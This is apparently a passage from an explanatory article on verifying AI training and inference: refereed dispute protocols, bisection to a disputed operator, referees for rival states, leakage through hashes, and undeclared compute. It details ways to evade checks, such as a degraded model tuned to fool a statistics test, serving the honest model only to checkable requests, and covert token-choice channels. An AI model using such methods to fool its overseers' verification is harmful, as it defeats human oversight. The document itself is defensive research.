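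The shared seed makes DiFR harder to evade than a simpler test that measures how surprising the provider's tokens are on average. Karvonen and colleagues defeated the simpler test by running a model with 4-bit weights and adjusting its temperature until the average matched, but DiFR still detected the change.

The measurements used false-positive rates of up to 1%. At 1%, a verifier that checked 1,000 honest batches could flag ten of them, so one flagged batch justifies a closer look but not an automatic penalty. Checking more tokens reduces the risk of a false flag, provided that the calibration included the provider's hardware and software.

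### Patterns that one operator can't show

Pooling mismatches can reveal a bias even when each deviation is too small to prove anything. Suppose a shopping assistant has to choose between two brands whose scores are so close that rounding could decide. In 20 such cases where the provider's choice differs from the verifier's, the provider always picks brand X. A leaf check would accept each output because it is within the tolerance. If rounding were equally likely to favor either brand, the chance of the provider picking X all 20 times would be about one in a million.

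If the verifier searches 1,000 brands for a suspicious streak, the chance of finding one by accident rises to about one in 1,000, so it should name the brand before collecting the data. Rounding on a particular GPU can also be biased in the same direction every time, so the verifier should run the same prompts on the provider's type of hardware. If the bias appears there too, it doesn't count against the provider.

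Pooling can also hide a rare event. A provider that changes one payment instruction among a million replies barely affects the average. Someone who reruns that reply can detect the change, and bisection can then find the step where the two computations diverge. Pooled checks are therefore better for catching a cheaper model or a steady bias, while bisection is better for a single altered result.

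### Why an error doesn't prove intent

A leaf check can show that an output doesn't follow from the agreed inputs. Gensyn notes that Verde only checks whether the declared model produced the output, not whether the model is right. The check also doesn't show what the losing party intended, so the referee can only infer it.

The size of an error is weak evidence of whether it was deliberate. Hardware faults can cause tiny or enormous errors, and a careful cheater keeps its changes small. Repeated errors are also ambiguous. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It kept the company's models from choosing the most likely tokens, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The errors were large and persistent, but they were accidental and damaged Anthropic's own product.

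Checking what the errors correlate with is more informative. Errors from a hardware fault are tied to a device, so they should stop when the party moves the work to another GPU. Errors from a bug are tied to a software version. If the errors depend on the customer, the topic or the chance of being checked, an accident is much less likely. For example, anyone with the weights can easily check replies at temperature zero, where the model always picks its top-ranked token. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could run the proper model for those requests and a degraded one for all others. A simple configuration error would probably affect both kinds of request.

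A mismatch that benefits someone also suggests intent but doesn't prove it. Reduced precision saves the provider money but can result from one wrong setting. A planted backdoor is harder to explain as an accident because it requires a specific change to the data or weights that serves someone's purpose.

The conclusion also depends on how common each cause is. Suppose a job takes 1,000 GPU-hours, so about one in 1,900 such jobs contains a hardware error. If parties cheat on one job in 10,000, about 84% of the wrong results from these two causes come from hardware errors. If they cheat on one in 100, only about 5% do. The referee sees the same failed leaf check in both cases and usually doesn't know how often parties cheat.

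### Strict liability or graded penalties

Most dispute protocols ignore intent and use *strict liability*, under which whoever loses the leaf check loses the deposit, whatever the reason. The referee doesn't have to judge excuses it can't verify, and parties have a reason to test their hardware. On a small job, an honest party loses little on average, about $11 if the deposit is $20,000 and the chance of a hardware error is one in 1,900.

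Under strict liability, an honest party that used 10,000 GPUs for a run and didn't look for faults would almost certainly lose its deposit if someone checked the whole run. Even a party that uses a system like AEGIS would need to buy insurance or charge more. This could leave the market to a few large companies that can afford the losses. Strict liability also penalizes a party for mismatches caused by an ambiguous specification, which it couldn't have prevented by testing its hardware.

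A graded system would reserve the largest penalties for cases with evidence of intent. TAO's leniency toward honest providers with new hardware is a step toward this. A party whose hardware is suspected of a fault could repeat the work on another machine and stop using the faulty GPU.

But leniency also helps cheaters. If a first offense goes unpunished, an adversary can cheat once from each of many accounts and blame a faulty GPU every time. So even the penalty for an apparent accident has to be large enough to deter cheating. A graded system can penalize more heavily when the errors are concentrated on a particular customer or topic, but it can't safely go below this minimum.

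The exception is a party that corrects its result before anyone challenges it. It gives up whatever it might have gained from the wrong output, so the client can safely penalize it only for the delay. This gives a party that finds a fault in its own hardware a reason to report it.

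## Choosing a referee and protecting secrets between rivals

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, have agreed on rules for training AI models. A declares a training run, and B wants to know whether A ran the program it declared. Under refereed delegation, B would run the same program and compare results, but it would need A's code, data and weights, which A has good reason to keep secret. Two competing companies under the same regulator would face the same problem. The rivals need a referee that both accept and a way to repeat the computation without revealing these secrets to each other.

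### What to agree in advance

Once a dispute has started, whoever is losing has a reason to argue about the rules. The two sides therefore have to settle six things before the run begins:

| Item | What they fix | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Hashes of the code, the computational graph and the software versions | A declares a harmless program after the run |
| Inputs | Hashes of the initial weights, the random seed and the data in order | A swaps in harmless data |
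| Numerical rules | Number format, order of additions, and exact bits or a tolerance | A rounding difference looks like a violation |
| Commitments | How often A hashes its state, and who keeps the hashes | A changes its account of the run during the dispute |
| Deadlines | The time for each answer and the penalty for missing it | Either side blocks a verdict by staying silent |
| Referee | Who runs the leaf check and who may see the data | The loser rejects the verdict |

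*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests that A should hash its settings and training data at the start, before it knows which weights the run will produce, so that it can't prepare a false history that leads to them. Hashing all the data at the start is harder with reinforcement learning, because the model generates part of its own training data during the run. A could hash each batch as it appears, but it could still throw away batches it didn't like.

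Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. A missed deadline is more ambiguous, because a cable may have failed. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a series of investigative steps, each revealing more than the last, until they can attribute the problem to error or malice. If B treated every mismatch as a violation, false alarms would soon destroy the agreement.

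### Four possible referees

| Referee | What it must compute | What a corrupt one could do |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly built machine | One operator, plus hashes of its inputs and output | Give a false verdict on a secret signal, or leak the inputs |
| International body | The same, or long stretches of the run if it also hosts the rerun | Favor one side, stall, or pass secrets to a member country |
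| Panel with members from each side | The same operator, once per member | Block a unanimous verdict, swing a majority one, or leak the inputs |
| Public ledger | Hashes, deadlines and at most a tiny step | Keep one side's messages out until its time runs out |

A jointly built machine could use trusted hardware, which signs a statement of what it ran. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a working proof of concept for participants who distrust each other. The participants first lock a list of the programs and data they have agreed to use. The processor then signs a report on the system it is running, and the participants check this report before submitting their data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the equivalent technology on GPUs suits limited tasks on one chip better than whole training runs. It may therefore suit a leaf check, which is small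 enough to run on one chip.

But both countries would have to trust the chip's maker, which Cankaya considers almost impossible for rival states. Researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An attacker can sabotage a chip during manufacturing without adding or moving any component, and even an electron microscope would probably not reveal the change.

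Cankaya proposes a panel of three small computer clusters, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. They use different hardware and software but receive the same inputs, and no result leaves the room unless all three agree. One corrupt cluster can therefore block a verdict but can't force a false one. Under majority rule, no single cluster could block a verdict, but the third party would decide whenever A and B disagreed. TAO's committee needs an honest majority, which a panel drawn equally from two rivals can't guarantee.

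A public ledger is good at recording hashes and enforcing deadlines, but it would publish any tensor a party sent it. Rivals could use a ledger for those two tasks and run the leaf check somewhere private.

### How much trust a small leaf check saves

Nobody has to trust the referee's arithmetic, because each side can repeat the leaf check on its own machine. The check runs only one operator, which an ordinary computer can handle. Agatha's method narrows the dispute further, to one addition or multiplication that people could work out on paper. If both sides sign every message, anyone can also confirm later that the referee followed the search correctly. A corrupt referee could still ignore messages or misreport when they arrived, but it couldn't hide a wrong calculation.

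This works only if the arithmetic is exact. If the rules allow a tolerance, honest members with different GPUs may disagree about a borderline result, and each side can report whichever answer suits it.

Repeating the check with more referees also makes leaks more likely. Suppose each of three referees has a 90% chance of being honest, independently of the others. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest, which is good for catching a false calculation, but there is also a 27% chance that at least one is dishonest and could leak the data.

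The rerun is the step that still requires the most trust. A dispute can start only if somebody honestly reruns the stretch of computation in question and gets a different result, which takes a cluster rather than a laptop. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that B may want to use the same type of chip as A, and that a backdoor in that chip could make the rerun match A's claim. B could instead convert the program to its own hardware or emulate A's chips. One expert they interviewed estimated that emulation costs around 10,000 times as much as running the chip, so it is practical only at a very small scale. A leaf check is small enough, and *Hawkeye* already reproduces the matrix multiplications of some Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. B can therefore check the last operator without trusting A's chips, but cannot check the whole run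 this way.

### What a dispute reveals

In most rounds of a dispute, the parties exchange only hashes, but a hash hides data only if nobody can guess the data. If B suspects that A trained on a certain public dataset, B can hash that dataset the same way and look for a match.

Short items are even easier to guess. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if each hash covers one token of a model's reply, B could hash every token in a 200,000-token vocabulary in advance and read the whole reply. They assume, as a worst case, that a specialized chip can try 200 trillion hashes per second. If each token has about 1,000 plausible successors, one such chip could recover sequences of nearly seven tokens in a month. They therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens under each hash.

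Membership proofs have the same weakness, because they include hashes of neighboring items. If each item is a pair of 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ possibilities, and the same chip could try them all in about 26 hours. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to each item before hashing it. Two honest runs will then produce matching hashes only if they use the same strings, so A must supply the strings along with its other inputs.

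In Verde, the referee also has the computational graph, the initial weights and the training data from the start. This is fine if the referee is the client who ordered the job, but here it would reveal A's design. A could instead commit to the graph and data and open only the disputed parts, as TAO does with its graph and weights. But the number of records would still reveal how many operators the model has, and the opened record would reveal the settings of one of them.

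The leaf check exposes the actual numbers. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix contains about 17 million numbers, or 0.2% of a model with 8 billion parameters. If B could start disputes freely, it could collect the whole model in about 480 disputes. Narrowing each dispute to a single multiplication would expose only two numbers but would require more rounds.

Even a bare verdict can leak information. Cankaya notes that a dishonest machine on a panel can transmit one bit by deliberately disagreeing. The two sides therefore need to limit how many such faults they will tolerate before investigating.

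### Rerunning the work in a shared facility

The rerun is a much bigger risk to A's secrets than the leaf check, because it needs all the inputs. Shavit addressed this in 2023 with a plan for monitoring large training runs. Chips would occasionally save hashes of the weights in their memory, and A would keep a full record of each run. B couldn't simply repeat the run, since that would cost as much as the original and small hardware differences would make the results drift apart. Instead, the two countries would use a *trusted cluster* with no connection to the outside world:

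1. B chooses a few segments of the run and gives the cluster the hashes of their inputs.
2. A supplies the inputs, and the cluster checks them against the hashes.
3. The cluster repeats the training steps and checks that the resulting weights are close enough to those A recorded.
4. It reports only whether A passed.

A neutral third party could run the cluster, or A and B could oversee it together. Scher and Thiergart (2024) called this kind of mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They estimated that most of the verification methods they surveyed needed years of research, although inspectors with physical access to data centers could often make up for missing technology.

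Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of the cluster. B would supply and guard the chips, so it could trust the results. A would supervise their use and control everything that left the building, including the staff. Neither country would have to trust the other's computers, but A would have to be sure it had blocked every way for secrets to get out.

Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would supply the commitments for such reruns. It would hash all the traffic between a data center and the outside world. Fiber-optic splitters would give A a copy of everything the device sent to B, so A could confirm that it sent only hashes. B would later pick records for a separate facility to rerun. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. A would have to store the underlying data, which Cankaya and colleagues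 estimate at up to 1,260 petabytes a year for a data center with 100,000 GPUs. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center.

In Cankaya's three-cluster proposal, the fast chips that do the rerun never see the result A claimed. A small, simple device compares the two results, so a compromised chip can't copy the expected answer. But A supplies the inputs and might find a way to hide the answer in them. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

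If the three clusters disagree, the proposal calls for an investigation but doesn't specify how to conduct it. Bisection would be a natural first step. The clusters could exchange hashes inside the sealed room, find the first operator on which they differ, and each run it again. This could show whether one cluster had made an error, and no tensor would have to leave the building. The clusters would need bitwise reproducible software, like that used to train Open-1B.

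### Authorized verifiers and cryptographic proofs

Two companies in the same country may not need a shared facility. They could instead give their data to auditors approved by the regulator. Yao and colleagues designed TAO for models with public weights, but suggest that owners of closed models could share commitments with selected parties. Each auditor needs enough hardware for the rerun. The public has to trust that at least one auditor is honest, and each company has to trust that none will steal its model, so adding auditors helps the public but increases the companies' risk.

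A *zero-knowledge* proof convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A could use one to show that a disputed operator's output follows from its hidden inputs, without showing anyone else the tensors. Shavit ruled out such proofs in 2023 because they were too slow for long stretches of training, but proving a single operator takes far less computation. If the operator accounts for a hundredth of the model's computation, as Arun and colleagues estimate, a proof with FlashProve's overhead would take about as much computation as running the model once. The operator would also need an exact numerical definition. Such a proof doesn't help B find the disputed operator, so somebody with access to A's inputs still has to do the rerun.

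### What exists so far

| Component | Status |
|---|---|
| Search for a disputed operator | In use at Gensyn (Verde); prototype with a tolerance (TAO) |
| Exactly repeatable training | Demonstrated on a model with 1.6 billion parameters |
| Shared confidential machine | Proof of concept |
| Proof of inference that hides the weights | Prototype |
| Device that hashes all data-center traffic | Design; similar parts are in use elsewhere |
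| Rerun facility for rival countries | Proposal |

The hashing device could be the easiest missing piece to test. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record trading traffic, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. The demonstration would need only one AI server, the device and one server for the rerun. A facility for rival countries also needs guards, inspection rules and a site that both governments accept.

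### Computation that nobody declares

Every dispute starts from a declared result. If A secretly trains a second model, there is no claim to challenge, and even a perfect referee checking the first model would find nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared computation as a separate problem, which includes both unreported work in known data centers and unreported data centers.

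Reruns help a little with the known data centers, because they show how much computing the declared work needed. Suppose A has 10,000 GPUs in a data center for 30 days, or 7.2 million GPU-hours, and the declared work accounts for 6.5 million. The remaining 700,000 GPU-hours could keep almost 1,000 GPUs busy all month. B could look for such gaps with power meters, but Baker and colleagues warn that these measurements are imprecise and could miss a small secret project.

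The hashing device would make it harder to get the results of secret work out of the building. But if the rerun allows for rounding differences, A can hide information in its choice of tokens. Cankaya and colleagues put the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At full capacity, a data center with 200,000 GPUs could send out a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. Requiring the rerun to match bit for bit would close this channel.

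None of this applies to a hidden data center. A reader commenting on the online version of Cankaya's draft objects that the countries would at least need a trusted way to track chips. Cankaya agrees, and considers the solution more political than technical. Shavit proposed a worldwide register of chip owners, backed by random inspections. With ten million chips in the world, about 232 inspectors could have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end, which is fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-center GPUs in 2023, so the world has probably passed ten million chips by now. The inspectors can also only sample chips that are on the register.
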